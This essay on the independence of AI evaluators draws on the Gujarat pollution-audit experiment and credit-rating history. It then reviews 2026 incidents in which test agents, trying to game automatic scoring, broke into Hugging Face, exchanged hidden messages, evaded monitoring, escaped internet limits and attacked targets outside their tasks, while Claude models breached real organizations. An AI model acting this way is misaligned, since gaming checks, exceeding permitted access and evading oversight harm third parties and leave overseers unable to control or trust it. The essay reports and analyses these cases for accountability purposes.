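Even AI evaluators that charge nothing can have a reason to hold back criticism. They need access to unreleased models, which the developer can grant or withdraw. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

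A simple condition shows when honesty pays. Suppose an auditor has found that a model exceeds a capability threshold, and can either report this or give the model a false pass. Honest reporting is the better choice financially if

q × L > h × V

Here q is the chance that someone exposes the false pass, and L is what the auditor would then lose. The variable h is the chance that the auditor loses the client by giving a critical report, and V is the value of that client's future business.

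Suppose, using invented numbers, that a client will pay its auditor $5 million in future fees, and that a critical report has a 40% chance of losing the client. Reporting honestly then costs the auditor $2 million on average. If a false pass has only a 5% chance of being exposed, the penalty must exceed $40 million to outweigh that cost. A small audit firm may be worth less than that, and it cannot lose more than it has. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% lowers the necessary penalty to $10 million. If the client cannot dismiss the auditor, honesty costs the auditor nothing, and even a small penalty is enough.

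Losing other clients can also be a penalty. Suppose an auditor would lose all its clients if exposed, and each client is worth the same amount. With the chances above, the auditor would earn more by being honest only if it had more than eight clients (0.40 divided by 0.05). For an AI auditor, that would mean working for most of the twelve developers that METR has counted as having published safety frameworks. Even then, some developers might prefer an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

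The condition leaves out professional pride, which makes auditors more honest than it predicts, and unconscious bias, which penalties may not correct. The condition also suggests a particular problem with audits for dangerous capabilities, where a false pass may go unnoticed for years if nobody misuses the model. The chance of exposure could then be very low unless someone deliberately checks the auditor's work.

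### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where a court had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors measured pollution at each factory in three seasons of the year and sent their readings to the regulator.

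This system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams, reconsidered them every two years, and could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements and made up the readings.

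The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
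- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also did backchecks at plants in the ordinary system, which let the researchers compare auditors' honesty in the two groups. The table shows the results. Particulates are fine particles in the smoke from a plant's boiler, and "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

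| Measure | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' passes over backcheck passes, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

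Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did. The new system cut false passes across all pollutants by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

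Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit. Accurate reports made the worst polluters expect severe penalties, while other plants had less reason to spend money on cleaning up. An accurate AI audit could have a similarly uneven effect if developers expect a serious response only to the most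 alarming findings.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not determine how much each contributed. Readings at plants in the new system rose sharply when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that this part helped. But the parts depend on each other. Without backchecks, auditors could take the higher fee and continue to invent readings, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract clients. The researchers estimated costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant, but considered these numbers far from definitive.

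The experiment lasted two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. The new system also did not increase participation. In both groups, roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, some because they disputed that the rules applied to them.

### What may not carry over to AI

Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, so the researchers could assign one at random and expect it to be competent. Few organizations can assess a frontier model, and they specialize. Random assignment could send a team that studies deception to assess a biological threshold, or send an auditor to a company whose rival it advises. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client, as they would with AI.

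Backchecks would also be harder for AI audits. In Gujarat, a second inspector measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same procedure, so a large gap between the two readings usually meant that the first was wrong. Two honest evaluators of an AI model can disagree because they used different scaffolds or token budgets, or because they scored cheating differently. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed enormously depending on how cheating was scored. Paying auditors for agreement could even discourage good work, because it would give them a reason to use the most common method when an unusual one might uncover more.

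Backchecks would still work for the facts behind a judgment. A second team could confirm which model version the auditor tested, how much computing time the tests used, whether the safety filters were on, and whether the published score matches the logs. The team could also repeat a random sample of automated tests with identical settings. These checks would expose invented or selectively reported results, but not a poor choice of test.

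The regulator's role also matters. Gujarat's regulator had legal limits to enforce and regularly used its powers. In the year before the study, it disconnected the utilities of about 10% of the plants that filed audits. AI developers, by contrast, write most of their own thresholds, so an auditor who proves that a model has crossed one may have shown only that the company should follow its own policy.

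### Credit ratings and company accounts

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could effectively shop for a good rating. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits might repeat this mistake.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how business interests affected ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Some people at the agency therefore had more accurate assessments than the ratings it sold. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one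 paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. This is a correlation, but it is what the condition for honest reporting would predict.

Credit ratings also show why reputation may not be enough to keep auditors honest. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated markets do not reliably produce good reports without regulatory oversight, although in theory an agency with few competitors should stay honest to protect its valuable reputation. This lesson applies directly to AI auditing, which is likely to have few providers for some time. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. Upfront payment makes it harder for an issuer to reward an agency for a good rating, but the issuer still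 chooses the agency.

After the energy company Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of US public companies under a private non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, recommended making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this. New rules limited the other services an auditor could sell to a client, but companies continued to hire and pay their auditors.

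Accounting reform mainly raised the penalty for a bad audit and the chance of exposing it, but did much less to stop clients from dismissing auditors they disliked. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost nearly all its business after the scandal, but the risk of such a large penalty had not prevented the failure. Relying on exposure and penalties suits a field where an inspector can reopen the files and show that the auditor broke an accepted standard. AI auditing has fewer such standards, so it is more important to protect auditors from losing income or access over an unwelcome finding.

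### How AI evaluators get their money

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It relies on donations, apart from a small amount it earns by advising the European Commission's AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. An early large grant came through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research organization RAND, of which METR was to receive about $17 million.

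METR's budget has since grown considerably. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the money as new commitments and doubles it to get an annual figure of $142 million. That annual figure is unreliable because donors may spread a commitment over several years and may not repeat it.

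METR does accept free computing time from developers, sometimes in large amounts. In March, someone stole one of its access keys and used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. The credits, which a developer had given METR for free, would have covered roughly 7,000 of AISI's long runs on a simulated network, at about $85 each. METR can replace free credits with donated money, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

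Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Fees have a practical advantage because a company that needs more audits pays for more auditors, while donors may lose interest. Epoch AI relies mainly on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. An organization with one dominant donor depends on that donor instead of on a client, but the donor usually has less to gain from a favorable report on a particular model.

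Critics have questioned whether METR's donors are independent of Anthropic. The writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR's support can be traced to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation, Good Ventures, holds Anthropic shares. Protos reported the claim without checking it, and quoted Moskovitz as saying that he gets no personal benefit from the shares. METR's website does not list Good Ventures or its close partner, Coefficient Giving, as supporters, but the list is incomplete. Such claims would be much easier to check if auditors had to publish all large donations and those donors' holdings in AI companies.

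Personal ties may be a bigger problem than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to decline the work under accountants' independence rules. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but they could give its staff a reason to be gentle even if it refuses fees.

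### Would the proposed remedies work?

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund that pays evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. The fund removes the direct link between an evaluator's report and its fee. It does little good if the developer still chooses the evaluator, since the evaluator then needs to please the developer to get its share. Companies that contribute voluntarily could also jointly threaten to stop. The fund would work better if contributions were compulsory and fixed in advance, and if someone independent of the companies decided how to spend the money.

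A flat fee worked in Gujarat because it covered the cost of measurement and backchecks discouraged auditors from skipping the work. In an AI audit, a flat fee would reward the auditor for spending less on elicitation, which could make a dangerous model look safe. The pool should therefore pay for computing time separately.

Assigning auditors would more directly address the problem of developers choosing their own evaluators. Full random assignment is impractical with so few qualified teams, but an outside body could choose from a short list and let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as the team's work for a rival. An insurer could also pick the auditor. Or a developer could admit several teams, as more than 200 researchers and evaluators recommended in an open letter in September. Each team would then find it riskier to overlook a problem that another might report. But the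 developer could still reward the most lenient team with more work, so admitting several teams does not fully replace assignment.

Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a developer and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend them in both directions, because auditors may go easy on former colleagues or on a company where they hope to work. Cooling-off periods would not prevent auditors and company staff from growing close during a long audit. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that embedded auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Auditing organizations could rotate their staff to reduce this risk, but each replacement would need time to learn how the company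 works.

Accreditation would let an outside body test whether auditors are competent and independent. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of accreditation, with endorsements for particular specialties. Desai notes that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who is qualified to do them. Certified auditors in Gujarat falsified readings on a large scale, which suggests that accreditation alone won't be enough. Accreditation may also be premature for some tests. If experts don't yet agree on how to measure a capability, an accreditor can confirm that an auditor has a conflict-of-interest policy and good records, but not that its conclusions are right. California's new independence rules for verification organizations will face the same difficulty.

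Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. A private non-profit would write the standards, the government would approve them, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be much more likely to expose bad audits if it read unredacted reports and repeated some of the tests than if it reviewed only procedures. But it would need its own experts and secure access to developers' secrets, which would increase both the demand for scarce experts and the number of people who could leak something. Siegel-Singh suggests a supplement that would take fewer resources: evaluators could share their work so that others can judge its quality. This is feasible for methods and many results, but not for details that would help an attacker.

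### Could strict rules leave too few auditors?

Money does not seem to be the main limit on auditing today. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, so auditing each of the twelve developers with published frameworks once at that level would cost at least $12 million. METR's recent funding commitments alone are almost six times that. But its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

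METR's website lists about 25 technical staff. METR has placed six evaluators at Anthropic, and doing the same at all twelve developers would take 72 people. Chiodo argues that an audit team also needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because only someone with the same expertise can properly check each person's work.

Strict independence rules could make this shortage worse, because the people who best understand how companies train frontier models have often worked for one recently. Barnes has said that METR must hire people who might otherwise join AI companies, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of training. Joe Benton, for example, recently moved to METR from Anthropic. Barring him from all auditing for two years would waste his current knowledge. A rule that barred him only from assessing Anthropic would prevent the most obvious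 conflict of interest and lose much less of that knowledge.

The objection is therefore strongest against rules that exclude people from the whole field, and much weaker against rules on payment, disclosure and dismissal, which exclude hardly anyone. In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate after their incentives changed, without new restrictions on who could do the job. The Gujarat result is only partly reassuring for AI, because METR already refuses fees and its remaining conflicts come from access and friendships.

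Dividing the work would help with both problems. Accountants and security auditors who have never worked for an AI company can check whether the released model is the one that evaluators tested, whether managers saw the results and whether anyone altered the records. Specialists with ties to the industry could concentrate on what the model can do, and a second team from another organization could review their judgment whenever they clear a model that is close to a threshold.

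## What have companies done when a test or an incident raised the alarm?

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training and testing after their models attacked real organizations. OpenAI also delayed one model and shelved another. An auditor's warning is only useful if the company is willing to take steps like these. In most of these cases, however, the companies acted on their own tests or after an incident, rather than on an auditor's warning, and their safety frameworks left most of the decisions to them.

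### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure what they could do.

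The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI had missed at least three earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about similar activity, and the on-call staff decided that the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The leaders of that response did not realize that the agents had been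 communicating, although the internal team had seen this in May. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 the agents were in contact again.

The attack on Hugging Face was at its worst from July 11 to 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on July 20 it found that they were responsible. It said so publicly on July 21. OpenAI therefore took 22 days from the June 27 alert to start shutting down the test, and a week from the end of the worst activity to learn that its agents were responsible.

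OpenAI's framework would not have required much more. It ties a halt in development to a capability threshold and, like the other frameworks, mainly concerns what a model can do. OpenAI promises to check any evidence that safeguards are not working and to review whether they are sufficient. GPT-5.6 Sol was at the High level for cyber capability, which calls for safeguards against a misbehaving model in "large-scale internal deployment", but it is not clear that a test counts as deployment. The decision to stop training was therefore largely voluntary.

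### What METR and Redwood could investigate

By July 29, OpenAI had brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behavior, according to an update to its first announcement of the incident (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI's offices. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning.

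They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to cheat on the test. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could get it to accept their answers. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared infrastructure and credentials. OpenAI later explained that its version of the scoring did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

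This evidence about the agents was detailed but covered only part of what had gone wrong. OpenAI limited the inquiry to July 7 to 13, which excluded the warnings in May and June and the later intrusion into its own systems. In his own summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the scope excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents got, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were good. The investigators took no payment. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims.

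Readers can therefore have some confidence in the account of why the agents attacked, especially because the investigators stated that, apart from redactions marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The inquiry offers no such support for OpenAI's claim that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. It also can't explain why staff let the test continue on June 27, the question most relevant to whether a company acts on a warning. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, the inquiry was an assessment of the agents rather than an audit of the company.

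The Decoder reports that METR has since called for systematic records of such incidents and independent investigations of their causes. METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behavior and, ideally, to retrain a model without parts of that data to see which parts contributed to the behavior. The training data could be important in this case because OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited parts of their environment when their usual tools were missing or broken, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it.

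### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewed each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, which was 39 days after it had traced the attack to its own agents. It quarantined the research model behind most of the attack, and Fortune (2026) reports that it has since deactivated the model.

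Much of OpenAI's AI development continued during these pauses, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work, according to Fortune's August 18 report. OpenAI announced the two-week pause that same day, in the past tense, so outsiders could not check during the pause what had stopped.

The lasting change may be a new rule for handling alerts. If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI now alerts its safety, security and research teams at once and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, the staff on call had let a test continue without understanding what the agents were doing. Under the new rule, that uncertainty would be a reason to stop. But the rule applies only if the monitoring rates the alert as serious enough, and METR and Redwood found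 flaws that summer that could have let agents avoid the monitoring.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period. That principle is sensible, but someone has to decide when the standards have been met, and at OpenAI the company itself decides. Axios notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems and several others in senior safety roles had recently left.

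### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that provided the test environment, had left them connected.

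In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. It had recognized that its target was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems and led to the breach of a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organization's application but stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real.

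The breaches had gone unnoticed since as early as April. Two of the organizations had not detected anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Occasional checks would probably have missed the breaches too. A random review of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review on July 23. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding the first suspicious transcripts, and had identified all three incidents by July 24. It notified Irregular and the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The account does not mention any rule that required Anthropic to stop the evaluations.

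On August 4, AISI reported another incident. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model had taken a series of unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, announced an in-depth analysis of this incident and the three earlier ones.

By then, Anthropic had also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by September 1, except in some high-risk environments. Anthropic had briefly stopped its in-house cyber tests and restarted them with new protections. According to Gizmodo, it had not announced an end date for its pause on outside cyber tests of unreleased models.

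Stopping the tests prevented further breaches but deprived Anthropic of evidence about how dangerous its unreleased models were becoming. A company that pauses evaluations while continuing to train may not notice that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic made this less likely by also pausing some of its training.

Anthropic had begun part of its response before the breaches came to light, because of what its models could do. Since early April, it had moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work. At about the same time, it decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns.

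Anthropic's explanation of the breaches became more critical over time. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the reasonable ground that it had given the models false information. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests that look for such behavior, including one with a faulty setup and no legitimate solution. A company that blames an operational failure will mainly repair its test environment, but if it blames misalignment, it also has to change how it trains models.

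### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra is the clearest test so far of a framework's instruction to halt. In early August, internal tests and expert assessments showed large improvements in Astra's coding and hacking abilities. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, and announced this the next day.

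OpenAI did not yet class Astra as Critical, so its framework called for extra safeguards during development but not a halt. The company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated testing environments, and monitored the model whenever it acted as an agent.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's delay of Astra may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic's decision on Mythos in April was similar, but it concerned public release rather than development.

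On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and developed working attacks from them. In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never had a model that it officially considered Critical without safeguards that it considered adequate, so the instruction to halt never led to a complete halt.

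A charitable explanation for this sequence is that OpenAI used the weeks of uncertainty to prepare safeguards, which its framework tells it to start doing before a model crosses a threshold. But outsiders would see the same sequence if a developer delayed a designation until it was ready to release the model. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know when the evidence became strong enough for the designation and what work on Astra continued in the meantime.

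OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still planning the revision on August 18, and the September 1 announcement applied the 2025 version's thresholds. That version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that, without a stated level of assurance, this "isn't much of a commitment". In Astra's case, OpenAI decided both what "sufficiently minimize" meant and whether it had met the requirement.

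OpenAI's safeguards were substantial. In its tests of attempts to get around the model's restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added filters and monitoring meant to catch requests the model did not refuse. It initially planned to offer advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers. It accepted that the monitoring may interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. The rollout began on September 3, according to AFP.

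OpenAI also tested whether Astra would behave as the agents in the Hugging Face attack had. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra had not taken part in the attack, but another internal model from its family had used material left by the earlier agents to give itself administrator access on July 19, so OpenAI had good reason to check.

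AISI's results for Astra were less reassuring. The Next Web reported on September 28, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), that a pre-release version had attacked targets outside its assigned task, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was simulated, and AISI had tested Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous activity.

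OpenAI found that Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, and AISI found the opposite. One possible reason is that OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks. A more skilled model will complete more attacks even if it attempts no more of them. OpenAI had also designed its test around one known incident, and a model that has learned to avoid that kind of behavior may still misbehave in a different setting. AISI's result means that OpenAI's perfect score was weak evidence that Astra would stay within its instructions in general, and the public learned this only after the rollout had begun. The result does not show that the public version would attack anyone, because that version has its filters on.

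### September's pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused some of its work again soon after the August restart. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run. By September 25, it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. This pause was broader than the one after the Hugging Face attack and had no set length.

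On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also carries a headline about this problem. Four weeks before the Journal's report, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date and praised it for staying within its authorized scope.

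OpenAI gave up more by shelving the model than it would have by adding filters, and it did so because of the model's behavior, not because of a new capability threshold. Its framework allows for this, since safeguards against a misaligned model can rely on evidence that the model follows instructions or on monitoring that catches it when it doesn't. But the framework doesn't set a failure rate at which OpenAI must cancel a release. Another company with the same test results could have released the model with closer monitoring and claimed to meet the same standard.

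### Two judgments by Anthropic

Whether a model is judged to have reached a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded, as Anthropic's June assessment of Mythos 5 shows. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that it had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

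These statements are compatible, because a model reaches CB-2 only if it can replace scarce experts, not just help them. A well-funded group may already employ experts, and a model that can't replace them could still save them months of work. That might be all the help the group needs to succeed, so a model could greatly increase the danger while remaining below the threshold.

Anthropic had redefined the threshold in May, only weeks before this judgment. Crossing it would have required protections over a wider set of uses. Anthropic may have had good scientific reasons for the new definition. An auditor could check whether the change mattered by applying the old definition to the same evidence. If the result differed, the auditor should ask what Anthropic knew about Mythos 5 when it rewrote the definition. SecureBio's review of the weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report gives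 outsiders some chance to examine the company's later reasoning.

In February, Anthropic had made a more general change to its rules. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from February 24, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

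Anthropic reasoned that it could not be the only company bound by such a rule, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a critical blog post. OpenAI and Google had published their own frameworks, but no other developer had promised to stop training, and the US government had not legislated. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a public roadmap of safety goals, which gu-log points out are not commitments.

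A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the dangerous capability will arrive anyway. The careful company will then have less influence over how people use that capability, and less money and fewer leading models for safety research. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure may also do better to admit this in advance.

Gu-log calls this reasoning pragmatic but "deeply unsettling". The main concern is that a pledge to pause is most valuable when a company has the most to lose by pausing. If Anthropic pauses only when it has a comfortable lead, it is least likely to pause in a close race, when it is also most tempted to neglect safety. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether it had a significant lead, because that depends on models its rivals have not released.

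The August pauses show that Anthropic will still stop some work without the pledge, but it chose which training to stop and when to restart. The old pledge would have given outsiders a standard, however imprecise, for judging whether the safeguards were adequate before training resumed.

### What prompted the companies to act

OpenAI's first training pause and Anthropic's each followed an incident. The delay of Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed internal tests. Press coverage does not appear to have caused any of the pauses, although another company's public disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own breaches.

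Outside evaluators had raised concerns before July. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its Frontier Risk Report, which concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without the knowledge of the people responsible for them. On June 26, METR also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested the same way. Two weeks later, agents trying to cheat on a test attacked Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. When OpenAI explained its slowdown in August, it cited the attack, its own evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its research, but not METR's warnings.

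OpenAI may have made changes in response to METR's warnings without announcing them. The warnings were also general and did not identify a particular test that OpenAI should stop. Still, what happened suggests that a plausible argument from an outsider has less effect than actual harm to someone.

Outside work did lead to smaller changes. OpenAI says it fixed the monitoring flaws that METR and Redwood found, and Anthropic began an analysis after AISI's report on Mythos 5. The companies could take these steps without giving up a launch. In November, OpenAI let in its four outside assessors, a decision ITPro attributes to political pressure. METR's November study of Anthropic may be a harder test, because Cotra reads it as showing that the company has crossed one of its own thresholds.

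### How much the public cases can represent

The public record contains only alarms that people noticed and disclosed. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but at least two of the organizations that Claude breached did not detect the breach. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might have found those incidents much later or not at all. A developer that has not searched its test records may have had similar incidents without knowing it.

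METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and ITPro report that California's November lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents involving that company alone. OpenAI replied that California is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. The two counts use different definitions, and the state has not proved its allegation, but the gap suggests that public lists may be far from complete.

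Whether a company discloses a warning also depends on how it responded. A developer that pauses training can present the decision as responsible, while one that continues has little reason to announce the warning. Suppose, for illustration, that companies receive 100 serious warnings and act on 50. If they disclose all 50 of those and only 10 of the rest, the public will see action in 50 of 60 cases, or 83%, when the true rate is 50%.

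Outside reports can't fully correct for this. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR offered companies a "silent exit option" and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies. These concessions were reasonable for a first attempt that needed four rivals to cooperate, but they make it harder to estimate how often companies ignore bad results.

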